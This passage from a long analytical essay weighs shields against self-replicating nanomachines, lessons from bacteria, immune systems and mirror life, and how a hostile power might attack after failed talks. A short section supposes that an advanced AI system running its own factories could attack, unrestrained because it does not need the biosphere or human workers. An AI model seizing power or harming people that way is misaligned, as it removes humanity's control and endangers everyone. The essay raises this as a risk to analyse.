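The other possibility comes from chemistry. Freitas suspects that diamond replicators could not copy themselves at outdoor temperatures. If he is right, a refrigerated factory could still make diamond machines, and these would work outdoors as long as they did not have to build diamond parts there. Defenders could then be factory-made diamond machines, while attackers that had to multiply in the field would need some other material, probably one closer to biology. Freitas concludes that replicators would become much easier to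 defend against. This would be a strong argument for defenders that do not replicate, but it rests on preliminary simulations.

### A shield that attacks what it protects

According to Freitas and Merkle, Bill Joy replied to Freitas in late 2000 that such a shield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. The numbers for the census fleet support his concern. A fleet that can inspect every plant and animal cell in a year could also kill them all in about a year, without copying itself. The monitors inside a person could likewise kill all of that person's cells in a day.

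Random mistakes would do little harm. If one inspection in a trillion killed a healthy cell, the fleet would kill ten million cells a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ a year. That is roughly the number in three human bodies, spread over all the plants and animals on Earth.

The danger is that every defender could share the same mistake. If their rules for recognising enemies happened to fit a common pollen grain or a harmless industrial machine, they would attack it everywhere at once, much as the immune system attacks the body's own healthy tissue in an autoimmune disease.

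Drexler's general remedy for design errors is to have several teams write programs independently, then run the programs together and have them vote. A shield could require such a vote before it killed anything, though an error shared by all the programs would still get through. The shield would also be safer if its monitors had no means of killing and the machines that did were kept in depots, but it would respond more slowly.

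Freitas and Merkle compare the response to an accident with firefighting. A kitchen fire needs only an extinguisher, a hotel fire needs sprinklers, and a forest fire needs bulldozers and aircraft. A shield that worked like this would do less damage after a false alarm, because it would begin with a small response. But self-replicating machines, unlike a fire, could hide or imitate the shield's own machines, and an outbreak with a τ of 100 seconds would leave little time to try a small response first.

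Someone might also turn the shield into a weapon. Drexler wanted a shield that would protect without threatening, and gave the example of an orbital system that would fire only at huge flights of missiles. Its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would have day-to-day command of it. Other countries could inspect the design and the production steps to confirm these limits. Marlow proposes a swarm with no command centre, so that an enemy could not capture one and the healthy parts of the swarm could attack a part that went wrong. He admits that if the swarm turned hostile on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it".

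These safeguards are hard to combine with a defence against new weapons. A shield with fixed rules cannot learn to recognise an attacker its designers never imagined. If the rules can be updated, anyone who holds or steals the authority to change them can add new targets. Drexler's example of a shield in orbit is much easier to make safe than a shield on the ground, because missiles, unlike hostile replicators, are easy to define in advance.

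Joy gave another reason for doubting any defence in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), where he told Casey Walker that attackers have the advantage because defence has to be perfect. He was speaking of nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and compared perfect defence to an immune system that could stop every virus, known or unknown. The standard is a little lower for a shield against replicators, because it can miss a few machines if it catches their descendants while the new outbreak is still small. But it has to keep catching them for as long as any survive.

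Freitas and Merkle reply to Joy that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups, leaving no defence against the first weapon. By late 2003 Joy himself was saying that "the good guys" needed a head start. Their reply is a good argument for research on defences, but it does not show that a finished shield would be safe to switch on, which was Joy's original concern.

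### The years before a shield exists

A shield made of molecular machines cannot exist before the technology that makes the weapon possible. Drexler expected the weapon to come first and warned of "a time of danger" while people worked on the shield. In a 1997 mailing-list message titled *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields. He tended to agree with Drexler that a stable world with such technology was possible, but worried that civilisation might not survive the transition to it.

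Drexler proposed several ways to shorten this period or delay the danger. The first country to build assemblers could give everyone sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each laboratory would have a diamond shell around a work space no wider than a human hair, and a charge would burn the contents if anyone tried to open it. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems could then compete to invent weapons and shields without releasing either. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space. The same country could also destroy its records of how it made the first assemblers, which would make it harder for others to do the same.

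He called such secrecy and controls "no more than delaying tactics". The laboratories would be good for testing whether a defender can catch an attacker, but a space as wide as a hair cannot recreate a forest, a storm or the difficulty of reaching an outbreak 10 km away. People would also learn from the tests how to design weapons.

Marlow agrees that the danger would be greatest at the start, and suggests putting the first laboratories in remote places, each with a fusion warhead. Sensors would detonate the warhead if escaped machines began to take it apart, for instance by breaking the vacuum around it. This might contain an accident at the site, but it wouldn't stop a state that built its weapon elsewhere.

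Some parts of a shield need no molecular machinery and could come first. Freitas recommended starting surveillance with ordinary instruments, and simulating attacks and countermeasures before anyone could build either. These preparations would mostly help against slow attackers, which conventional aircraft might be able to stop given days of warning, but would do very little against a replicator with a τ of 100 seconds.

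In 2006 Michael Vassar and Freitas drafted a defence plan called NanoShield, partly in response to Drexler's warning and Freitas's calculations. Their sponsor was the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit group concerned with threats to human survival. The foundation announced a fund for the plan in *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008). The fund's immediate goal was to pay for Freitas's $30,000 study of diamond replicators, and the foundation said it would not be paying for orbiting laser platforms or massive curtains of "utility fog" (swarms of tiny robots that link up) in the near future. The foundation still lists the plan on its website, as version 0.90.2.13.

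The study was a sensible place to start because it could show whether diamond replicators can multiply outdoors. If they cannot, a shield would not need to cope with the fastest diamond attackers, and its designers could concentrate on slower attackers that resemble living things. If they can, nobody yet has a defence that could reach them in time.

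## What do living replicators show about attack and defence?

Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without overrunning the biosphere, although the fastest copy themselves quickly enough to do it in a day. Organisms are the only replicators whose history we can study, so they provide the only direct evidence of what limits such growth and what happens when a limit is missing.

### Why bacteria have not eaten the world

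Most bacteria are short of food most of the time. When they land on suitable food, they multiply until it runs out, and then their growth slows or stops.

Many of the others get killed. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe viruses as the most common cause of death among bacteria. In the ocean, viruses kill roughly a fifth of all microbes every day. Single-celled predators called protists eat many more, bacteria poison their rivals, and animals' immune systems attack any that get inside. Over time, deaths almost exactly cancel births. In a population whose cells divide once a day, if births exceeded deaths by just one per cent, the population would grow twelvefold in a year.

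A replicator that suffers losses grows at the rate

r = 1/τ − δ

where τ is its replication time and δ its death rate. Losing a fifth of the population every day corresponds to a δ of 0.22 per day, so any replicator with a τ longer than about four and a half days would die out. The table shows how much the same losses would delay faster ones.

| τ | Time to grow a thousandfold without losses | With a fifth killed every day |
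|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 day | 7 days | 9 days |
| 3 days | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 30 days | 7 months | Never (numbers halve every 4 days) |

Natural enemies on this scale would make no difference to a fast machine, but if they could attack machines, they would destroy the slow ones that fire satellites cannot detect. Most natural enemies, however, could not harm a machine. A virus relies on its host's ribosomes to translate its genes, so it could not multiply in a machine that had none. A protist might swallow a machine but could not digest diamond. Cooper and Sweere note that some immune cells engulf latex beads and asbestos fibres without recognising them, but engulfing asbestos does not destroy it.

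A shortage of resources would still limit a machine, and a replicator closer to biology, such as an engineered microbe, would probably face most of the other limits too.

### Immune systems as working shields

Drexler compared his active shield to white blood cells, and the immune system shows that a defence made of tiny units can work without central command. It finds and kills invaders throughout the body and usually leaves the body's own cells alone.

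Immune defence also takes a large number of cells. An adult has nearly two trillion immune cells, weighing a little over a kilogram, in a body of some 36 trillion cells, or about one in every twenty. Freitas proposed only a hundred billion monitors for each person, and one for every 300,000 cells in the world's plants and animals. His numbers may still be adequate, because many immune cells recognise only one target each and stay idle until they meet it, whereas a monitor could recognise many. However, nobody has built a defence that works with so few monitors.

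The immune system also takes about a week to produce antibodies tailored to an unfamiliar germ, although its general-purpose defences react within hours. In that week, a replicator with a τ of one day would multiply a thousandfold. The body responds much faster the next time it meets the same germ, but this helps only those who survive the first infection.

Immune systems can damage the body they protect, and they can themselves be attacked. About one person in ten in Britain has an autoimmune disease. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributed to an estimated 11 million deaths worldwide in 2017. HIV does its harm by infecting the cells that coordinate the immune response.

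Vassar and Freitas, who drafted the NanoShield plan, pointed out that a planet, unlike a species, cannot survive such failures. Evolution has only had to make immune systems good enough for some individuals to survive and breed. If a shield stopped 999 of every 1,000 attacks, a species that lost one member in 1,000 would be barely affected, but a planet that faced 100 attacks would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one getting through. This comparison overstates the danger from slow attacks, because a shield that failed in one region might still save the others. It holds for an attack that has already spread across the planet when it begins.

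Variation among individuals gives a species another advantage over a shield built to a single design. People inherit different versions of the genes that help immune cells recognise infections, so a germ that evades one person's defences may not evade a neighbour's.

### Newcomers that met no defence

The fungus that causes chestnut blight came to North America from East Asia, where the local chestnuts resist it. Foresters noticed it in New York in 1904, and by about 1950 it had killed some four billion American chestnuts, nearly all the mature trees of the species. If it started from a single tree, the number of trees killed would have doubled every 17 months on average. Pennsylvania set up a commission in 1911 to stop the fungus by finding and felling infected trees, but gave up two years later. Birds, insects and wind carried the spores past the cleared areas, and many infected trees did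 not yet look ill. So even a slow replicator can win if the defenders cannot find it as quickly as it spreads. The species survives because the fungus does not kill the roots, which still send up new shoots.

Australia's campaign against rabbits is a closer parallel to an attack, because people released the replicator on purpose. In 1950 government scientists introduced the myxoma virus, which killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within two years the rabbit population had fallen from about 600 million to about 100 million. But the virus soon became milder, because mosquitoes carried it between rabbits and strains that left a rabbit alive longer had more chances to spread. The rabbits also became more resistant. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues found that a strain which killed about 90 per cent of wild rabbits at the start of the outbreak killed only about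 25 per cent of those born after seven years of epidemics. The survivors then rebuilt much of the population.

Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and water, are the only kind of replicator that has ever transformed the whole planet. They give off oxygen as waste, and oxygen was poisonous to much of the life around them. It began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, and organisms that could not tolerate it survived only in places it did not reach, such as deep mud. Too few fossils remain to show how many others died out.

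That change took many millions of years because the cyanobacteria were limited by their surroundings, not by how fast they could copy themselves. Photosynthesis today releases enough oxygen to fill the atmosphere in about 4,000 years, but decay and respiration use up nearly all of it. On the early Earth, iron and volcanic gases absorbed much of the rest. Heat would similarly limit Freitas's machines.

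### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms. All known life uses the same forms, with "right-handed" DNA and "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but RAND, an American research organisation, says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years. Biologists have thought much harder about how such a cell would fare in the wild than anyone has about how a self-replicating machine would, so it is the best available example of a replicator that existing life is not equipped to stop.

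In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had hoped to make one, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) summarised a 299-page technical report. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

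The argument is that living things recognise, attack and digest one another with molecules that fit together, and mirror-image molecules would fit as badly as a left-handed glove on a right hand. A virus could not infect a mirror cell, because the cell could not read the virus's genes. Protists might swallow a mirror cell but would struggle to digest it. They could not easily evolve the ability, according to a forum comment by Binder, who works on biosecurity and co-wrote the technical report, because even a tiny worm uses dozens of enzymes to digest bacteria and would need a new set for mirror bacteria. According to the report, such a set probably could not evolve even over millions of years.

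Immune systems would also struggle against mirror bacteria. They detect bacteria largely by the shape of certain molecules, and this detection activates many of the later defences. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Cooper and Sweere compare the likely effect with rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more defences than either disorder removes.

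How much harm a failure in part of the immune system does depends on how the parts are connected. Cooper and Sweere explain that if they work in parallel, working parts can partly make up for failed ones. If they work in series, one failure can disable the whole chain. An engineered shield has this second weakness because each step of its response depends on the one before.

The reversed chemistry that protects a mirror bacterium would also limit its diet. It could not easily use most natural sugars and amino acids, so it would depend mainly on nutrients whose molecules have no handedness. Cooper and Sweere expect this to slow its growth but not to starve it. Its population could still grow if its death rate fell by more than its birth rate. As an invented example, if an ordinary bacterium's birth and death rates are both 1 per day, its numbers stay level. A mirror version with a fifth of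 the births and a tenth of the deaths would double about once a week. Deaths may not fall that far, because cold, drought and competition for food kill bacteria of either kind.

### Why countermeasures might not be enough

Adamala and colleagues considered antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that kill bacteria. They concluded that these might protect some people and places but were very unlikely to stop the spread of mirror bacteria, mainly because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. According to the technical report, quoted by Hanks, editor of the science news site The Debrief, mirror viruses could lower the peak number of bacteria but had "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

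One reason for this also applies to an active shield. Cooper and Sweere point out that a predator with only one kind of prey cannot by itself wipe out that prey where the two mix freely, because the predators starve once the prey become scarce. The predator can succeed in a small or divided area, or if it has other food. Marlow's replicating defenders would likewise run out of material if they built copies only from dismantled attackers, so a shield would need to supply them from outside until they had found the last attacker.

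Cooper and Sweere expect some existing antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, although computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that others would bind less well to their targets. But antibiotics normally help the immune system to clear an infection. If the immune system hardly responded, every patient would be like someone with a severe immune deficiency, who can die of an infection even with the right drug.

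### Scientists who disagree

The strongest dissent has come from Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is "well beyond the reach of present-day science", because nobody can yet build even an ordinary living cell from its parts. He thinks the decision on restrictions can wait until someone does, and that research in the meantime could produce ways to detect and destroy mirror organisms. He also suspects that the immune system would react more strongly than the warning suggests, because the sugar chains on a bacterium's surface are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA.

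In *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, Uzoigwe (2025) goes further and hypothesizes that mirror organisms would face "almost insuperable disadvantages" and lose to the ordinary microbes that live in the body. The claim about competition is plausible where food is scarce, but ordinary microbes would have to keep mirror organisms out everywhere.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that mammals could mount a partial immune response to mirror microbes. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that the anthrax bacterium has a coat made of a mirror-image amino acid, and that a vaccine based on this material produced antibodies. They conclude that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but would probably lack the part of the response that depends on cutting up proteins. They also suggest that mirror microbes may already exist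 unnoticed, in which case the biosphere may be able to cope with them, but they know of no evidence that such microbes exist.

Even so, Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the risks of making a mirror organism far outweigh the benefits. The case against making one holds even without certainty about the immune system. Adamala and colleagues argue that other methods could produce the useful molecules, so making the cells would bring little benefit, and that a mistake could be irreversible.

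### Rules before the organism exists

According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, and no group is now known to be trying to create it. Adamala and colleagues asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror life, and funders not to support it. They did not ask for limits on most work on mirror molecules. Experts debated the proposal in 2025 at meetings in Manchester and Paris and at the US National Academies. *Mirror Life*, a policy brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before the technology arrives.

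The United States has gone furthest in restricting mirror-life research. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy does not ban privately funded work, which would take a new law, and it generally does not restrict purely computational research. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish their detailed rules. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

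Some of the remaining disagreement is about who should decide. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, reports that public science agencies paid for early research in the field, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the recent campaign against mirror life. A participant asked how other countries could make sure that the few able to do the research kept their promises. The panellists pointed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, and argued that countries had complied because they all benefited. This precedent is more encouraging for a technology nobody wants than for a weapon that one side believes it could use safely.

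### What evolution never had to plan

A machine made of diamond or sapphire would be even more foreign to living things than a mirror bacterium, but it would share the bacterium's weakness. The more a replicator's chemistry differs from that of its surroundings, the more work it has to do to turn those surroundings into parts.

The comparison with living replicators fails where an attacker can plan the release or design the machines. The chestnut fungus reached America by accident, probably on imported trees, and spread from wherever it landed. An attacker would choose the sites and timing, and could test the weapon against copies of the defences beforehand. The myxoma virus became milder because it needed living rabbits to spread, but an attacker's machines could carry a program that does not change in this way, and they would not have to keep working after their victims died.

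Defenders would also benefit if the machines could not evolve. Bacteria become resistant to drugs without anyone designing the resistance, and Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to do the same. Machines that cannot usefully mutate would not develop resistance this way, so a method that recognises and disables one design should keep working against its descendants, though a builder who was still free could release a different design.

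## What changes when a capable power attacks after talks fail?

Like the chestnut fungus, the machines in most of Freitas's paper follow no plan. His plankton, dust and lichen machines consume material and multiply until limits on food, light or heat stop them. Freitas considers a hostile owner in only one short section, where he assumes that both sides have equally good technology. A state that expected its negotiations to fail, or an advanced AI system that controlled its own factories, could do much more than release a machine and wait.

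### What planning adds

An attacker could plant seeds during the talks. Seeds cost little, dormant ones give off no heat, and nobody has built the fleet of monitors that could find them. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warned that sending insect-sized sabotage devices into another country would create "an ambiguous zone between war and peace". States have long tolerated spying in peacetime, so a victim that found a few such devices would not know whether they were there to spy or to start an invasion.

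Secret seeding also makes the talks more likely to fail, because the other side will underestimate the attacker and offer too little. The attacker could reveal the seeds to get a better settlement, but the other side would then start searching for them. Private information is one of Fearon's causes of bargaining failure, and it is especially hard to overcome here because revealing it would weaken the attacker.

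The attacker could release several designs at once. Suppose a shield stops any one design nine times out of ten. If the attacker releases ten designs and the shield's chances against each are independent, it will stop all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A shield that relied on something common to every design, such as waste heat, would do better, and the attacker would need another development programme for each extra design.

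An attacker could use decoys to exploit the shield's need to respond quickly. A fire that burns half a kilogram of wood a second gives off about 10 MW, as much as the colony that a fire satellite would detect, so arsonists could create many false outbreaks. The attacker could also scatter clusters of harmless particles that look like its machines. Defenders could tell decoys from a real colony by waiting, because decoys do not multiply. If the replication time τ is one day, they could check the next day whether the number had nearly tripled. But if τ is 100 seconds, they would not have time to wait and would have to respond to every alarm.

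An attacker could also strike the shield first. Satellites are an obvious target because there are so few of them. If τ is 100 seconds, disabling them for 40 minutes would remove all the warning they give. If τ is one day, the attacker would have to keep them disabled for three weeks, and their loss would warn the defenders.

Destroying the depots would be harder. A shield against fast attackers might have 19 million of them, too many to hit. The shield against slow attackers needs only about 25, which 25 missiles could destroy. But each depot would hold just a few kilograms of defenders, so the defending side could build a hundred times as many and hide them.

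An attacker would probably use replicators alongside other weapons. Gubrud describes war as a contest in which each side tries to suppress the other's capabilities first. By that standard, a machine that digests forests is a poor main weapon, because the enemy can still fire missiles while it works. Replicators might instead strip the insulation from power cables while missiles hit the factories that could replace it.

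### What might restrain the attacker

An attacker that needs the biosphere has a strong reason not to destroy it. Machines that ran on biomass alone would burn about three-quarters of the carbon in living things. Based on the later biomass census, that would add about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the 428 now in the air. At the usual estimate of 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, the Earth would eventually warm by about 1.6°C more, with few plants left to reabsorb the carbon. The attacker couldn't rely on distance for protection either, because a wind of 10 metres a second crosses 5,000 km in six days.

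Joy argued in 2000 that this restraint was weak because a weapon could affect only one region or one genetically distinct group, so an attacker need not be suicidal. Gubrud agreed that a germ programmed to kill people with certain DNA was possible, but called it "dangerous to its creators" and probably easy to defend against. Who is right depends on how reliably a builder can confine a replicator to its intended target.

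A society of machines would have less reason to hold back. Its industry would need sunlight, metal and cooling, but no food, so a replicator that ate only living things would do it little direct harm. Warming of 4°C would hardly affect it. Greater threats would be grey dust, which would darken its solar panels, and machines that eat plastic or cable insulation.

Human societies could not deter such a power by threatening to reply in kind. Gubrud points out that a weapon that kills people is useless against an enemy "who doesn't depend on people to run his war machine". An AI system that still relied on human crews to run its mines and power stations would destroy its own support by killing them, but automation would gradually remove that restraint. Binder expects full automation to end even an ordinary state's need for its citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, though its rulers would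 still need food.

Bases away from Earth could weaken the restraint further, but only if they could survive without supplies from Earth. Gubrud dismissed the idea that settlers could escape a war on Earth by moving into space. He expected any attempt to seize territory in space to start a war in which the settlers would be pursued and might be the first targets. He thought that distant settlements would, in the longer term, be out of reach of a first strike. That would make a surprise attack on them less tempting, but it would also give their owners somewhere to live if they ruined the Earth.

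Uncertainty about the outcome restrains any attacker, regardless of what it needs to survive. In a 1997 mailing-list discussion, Bostrom suggested that a power with advanced nanotechnology and no ethical motives would gain by eliminating its competitors if it could. Peter McCluskey (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, replied that this holds only if the attacker can reliably predict the outcome. A failed first strike leaves a powerful opponent with more reason to destroy the attacker.

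A simple calculation shows how much certainty the attacker would need. Let G be what it gains from a successful strike, L what it loses if the strike fails, and q the chance that its rival will strike first if it waits, at the same cost L. Striking is better than waiting only if the chance of success p satisfies

p > (1 − q) · L / (G + L)

Suppose the loss from a failed attack would be nine times the gain from a successful one. An attacker that sees no chance of its rival striking first (q = 0) should then strike only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of success. If it thinks there is an even chance that its rival will strike first, the threshold falls to 45 per cent. Fear of a rival's first strike can therefore remove much of the restraint that McCluskey described.

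### Can anyone call it back?

An attacker that wanted concessions would need a weapon it could limit. It could make the machines depend on an artificial ingredient. If the ingredient made up a millionth of each machine's weight, eight kilograms of it would allow 8,000 tonnes of machines, or one gram of machines for every person on Earth. No software fault could raise that limit, but the attacker would have to distribute the ingredient along with the seeds.

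A copy counter is less dependable. Growing from one gram to 8,000 tonnes takes 33 doublings, so the attacker could set the counter to stop replication at that point. By then there would be about 5 × 10²⁴ machines of the smallest design. If each machine carried two separate counters, and each counter broke once in a trillion copies, faults would accumulate over the generations and more than a thousand machines would end up with both counters broken. Any of them could restart the attack. With three counters per machine, there would almost certainly be no machine with all three broken.

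A stop signal would let the attacker end the attack when it chose. The defender would try to steal or forge the signal, but digital signatures could make forgery very hard, because a captured machine would contain only what it needed to check the signal, not to create it. The attacker would still have to get the signal to machines in soil, deep water and bodies, and any that missed it would keep copying themselves.

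Without such a signal, the weapon is of little use for bargaining once the attacker has released it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that complying will prevent the harm. If the attacker cannot stop the machines, the victim gains nothing by giving in. The attacker can still threaten to release them, but would lose that leverage by carrying out the threat.

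The speed of replication also affects how much time governments have to respond. If τ is 100 seconds, a government would hardly have time to meet before the attack reached the global heat limit. If τ is 30 days, a colony grows by only about a quarter in a week, so the two sides could negotiate while the attack was under way.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, judged that grey goo has "essentially no military and no commercial value" and only limited value to terrorists, but that it could be used for blackmail because each outbreak would be so expensive to clean up (quoted in Freitas 2006, *Molecular Manufacturing*). A blackmailer with a slow replicator could prove its control by stopping one outbreak. The victim would still have no guarantee against a second demand, because the blackmailer could not prove that it had destroyed every hidden seed.

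### Gubrud on the pressure to strike first

Gubrud was mainly concerned about war between roughly equal powers that both had self-replicating factories. He borrowed from nuclear strategy the idea that an arms race is unstable if pulling ahead gives a country a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first gives that advantage. He thought both kinds of instability were likely.

He imagined machines that copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes and run short of raw material within hours. Each generation of delay roughly doubles a country's disadvantage, so a country that starts an hour late is outnumbered 16 to one. Once the leader ran out of material, the follower would catch up in about an hour, so the leader would be tempted to attack before then. A weaker power would similarly be tempted to start building in secret and to strike when its rival found out.

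At sea and in orbit, the two sides' machines would mix. As their numbers grew, opposing machines would be closer to each other, so a strike would take less time. An attacker could send all its machines a coded order in advance to fire at the same moment. Even at the speed of light, a warning would take 17 milliseconds to cross 5,000 km of ocean, and by then most of the victim's machines might be gone.

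Nuclear strategists, however, have argued that first strikes are "least thinkable when arsenals are large", in the words of lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, because even a very efficient strike leaves the victim enough weapons to retaliate. Destroying 99 per cent of 100 warheads leaves one, but destroying 99 per cent of 10,000 leaves 100, enough to ruin most countries.

This argument applies only if the surviving weapons can still do unacceptable harm. A hundred nuclear warheads can, but what remains of a miniature submarine fleet probably cannot, so Gubrud's concern about mixed fleets still holds. A replicator that ate the biosphere would be more like a warhead, because even a few survivors could retaliate. It might deter a first strike between powers that both needed the biosphere, although each would have to trust the other never to release it by mistake.

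Gubrud called for complete nuclear disarmament, but he expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until molecular machinery was highly refined. After that, they might deter less, because replicating factories could dig shelters for whole populations and build interceptors in almost any number. Nuclear states might respond by expanding their arsenals to hundreds of thousands or millions of warheads, some designed to spread radiation that would disable small machines and kill all living things.

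Phoenix and Drexler also thought that military competition was the main danger. In their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which Freitas quotes at length, they argued that factories don't need free-living replicators and that other weapons would be "both easier to build and more likely to draw investment". They wanted people to consider the dangers "in the context of military competition and arms control". Drexler complained that same year that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from this competition.

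Their argument is convincing for a power that can keep making drones and missiles, which it can direct and stop. It is weaker for a power that expects to lose its factories, as one might after a failed negotiation, or one that wants to remove people from a large area and does not need the living things there.

### Output as military power

Binder and Davidson both expect military power to follow industrial output. War planners originally funded input-output tables like those Binder used, to find out how quickly industry could switch to making arms. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, without needing workers to make them or many soldiers to use them. A country with few people but plenty of raw materials could then become a great power. A two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year, and a two-month lead would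 mean about 14 times if it doubled every 16 days.

A lead could also widen without any fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy that grows faster as it gets larger:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one country starts with twice its rival's output. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the rival's has not quite doubled, and the leader produces 11 times as much.

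The formula treats each country as a separate economy. If the others trade with one another, the leader must start with more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The most convincing objection is that followers can copy what the leader invents. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it tried hard to prevent copying.

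It is less clear how large an advantage would be enough for military dominance. The summary of Davidson and MacAskill's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, apparently because economies have recently taken about 30 years to double. Such a lead would matter in a war between conventional forces, but it would protect less against a replicator that needs only a small seed.

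A rapid shift in power endangers negotiations because the weaker side can see its position getting worse. By Fearon's reasoning, it may prefer fighting now to accepting promises from a rival that will soon be far stronger. Trade might restrain it, but IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* warns that countries able to make everything for themselves will have less reason to stay on good terms.

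### A matched rival and an unmatched one

As a rough example of how much a head start helps a defender, suppose that a country begins making defensive machines at a rate of 10,000 tonnes a year once it learns how, and that this rate doubles every year. Suppose also that the attacker needs two years to build and seed its weapon. A shield with depots no more than 2 km from any point on land needs about 140,000 tonnes of defenders to hold attackers with a τ of 100 seconds.

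| Who learns first | Time the defender has to build | Defenders built | Share of the land covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, by two years | None | None | None |
| Both at once | 2 years | 43,000 tonnes | 31 per cent |
| The defender, by two years | 4 years | 216,000 tonnes | All, with half as much again in reserve |

Covering 31 per cent of the land would give much less than 31 per cent protection, because a fast outbreak could grow in the gaps. Waste heat would limit its density there to about six tonnes per depot-sized area, but each depot can hold off only about 74 kg of attackers. When the outbreak spread into protected land, it would outmatch the depots there by almost eighty to one.

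A matched defender would therefore have no working shield when the attack came. It would have to rely on deterrence, which might not work against an attacker that did not need the biosphere. A defender with a two-year lead could cover all the land and keep a reserve. If its output doubled every 16 days instead, it could build the whole shield in about four months, so a lead of a few months would be enough.

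Against attackers with a τ of one day, a head start matters much less. The shield needs only about a hundred kilograms of defenders, which even a late starter could make in a day if it knew how. The shield's success would depend on noticing the attack and keeping its depots hidden.

Drexler's hopes for a shield depended on one power having a large lead. Gubrud thought such a lead very unlikely, because several countries already had the necessary science and would hurry to catch up. Even a power with such a lead would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose its own order on the world. It would also need its rivals' permission to put defenders on their land, and an attacker would be least likely to allow them on its own territory, where it would grow its machines.

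### Banning machines that forage

Freitas proposed a moratorium only on foraging replicators built from non-biological parts. He left out living organisms because he thought existing rules on genetic engineering already covered them, and computer simulations because defenders would need them. Phoenix and Drexler later agreed that governments "can and should" prohibit anything like a dangerous self-replicating machine.

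The exemption for living organisms now looks like a weakness, because the first replicator able to spread in the wild would probably resemble an engineered microbe more than a diamond machine. The rules Freitas had in mind were American research guidelines. He described them as tacitly accepted worldwide, but a secret military programme could ignore them.

Countries would lose little by banning foraging machines. Binder doubts that they could agree to stop automating industry, because the profits would be enormous and a single country that refused would soon be far richer than the rest. "Someone would say yes," he writes. A foraging replicator offers no such profit, since a factory with fixed parts makes goods better. Countries could therefore ban the weapon without giving up automated industry. Freitas compared this with the law on explosives, which treats highway flares, fireworks and nuclear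 weapons very differently.

Any replicators that industry did use could follow the broadcast architecture, in which a machine copies itself only while it receives instructions from outside. In von Neumann's terms, the machine has the constructor but not the description. Freitas and Merkle argue that combining this design with a need for an artificial ingredient would almost eliminate the chance of copying outside a controlled setting.

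That protects against accidents, and partly against theft. It would not stop a state that wanted a weapon, because its engineers could add memory to store the plans on board. One version of the design requires fresh codes for each generation, but *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* points out that a designer could modify the machine to get around this.

The rule might still help inspectors. If a treaty allowed only machines that depend on broadcasts, an inspector could put a sample in a metal box that blocks radio signals, supply it with raw material and see whether it copies itself. Copying would be clear evidence of a violation, but a failure to copy would prove less because the machine might just be waiting.

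### Joy's relinquishment and its critics

Joy wanted to go further and give up the dangerous research altogether, which he called relinquishment. He pointed to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as evidence that countries can renounce whole classes of weapon. He accepted that verification would be difficult, but thought it possible if scientists and companies became much more open about their work.

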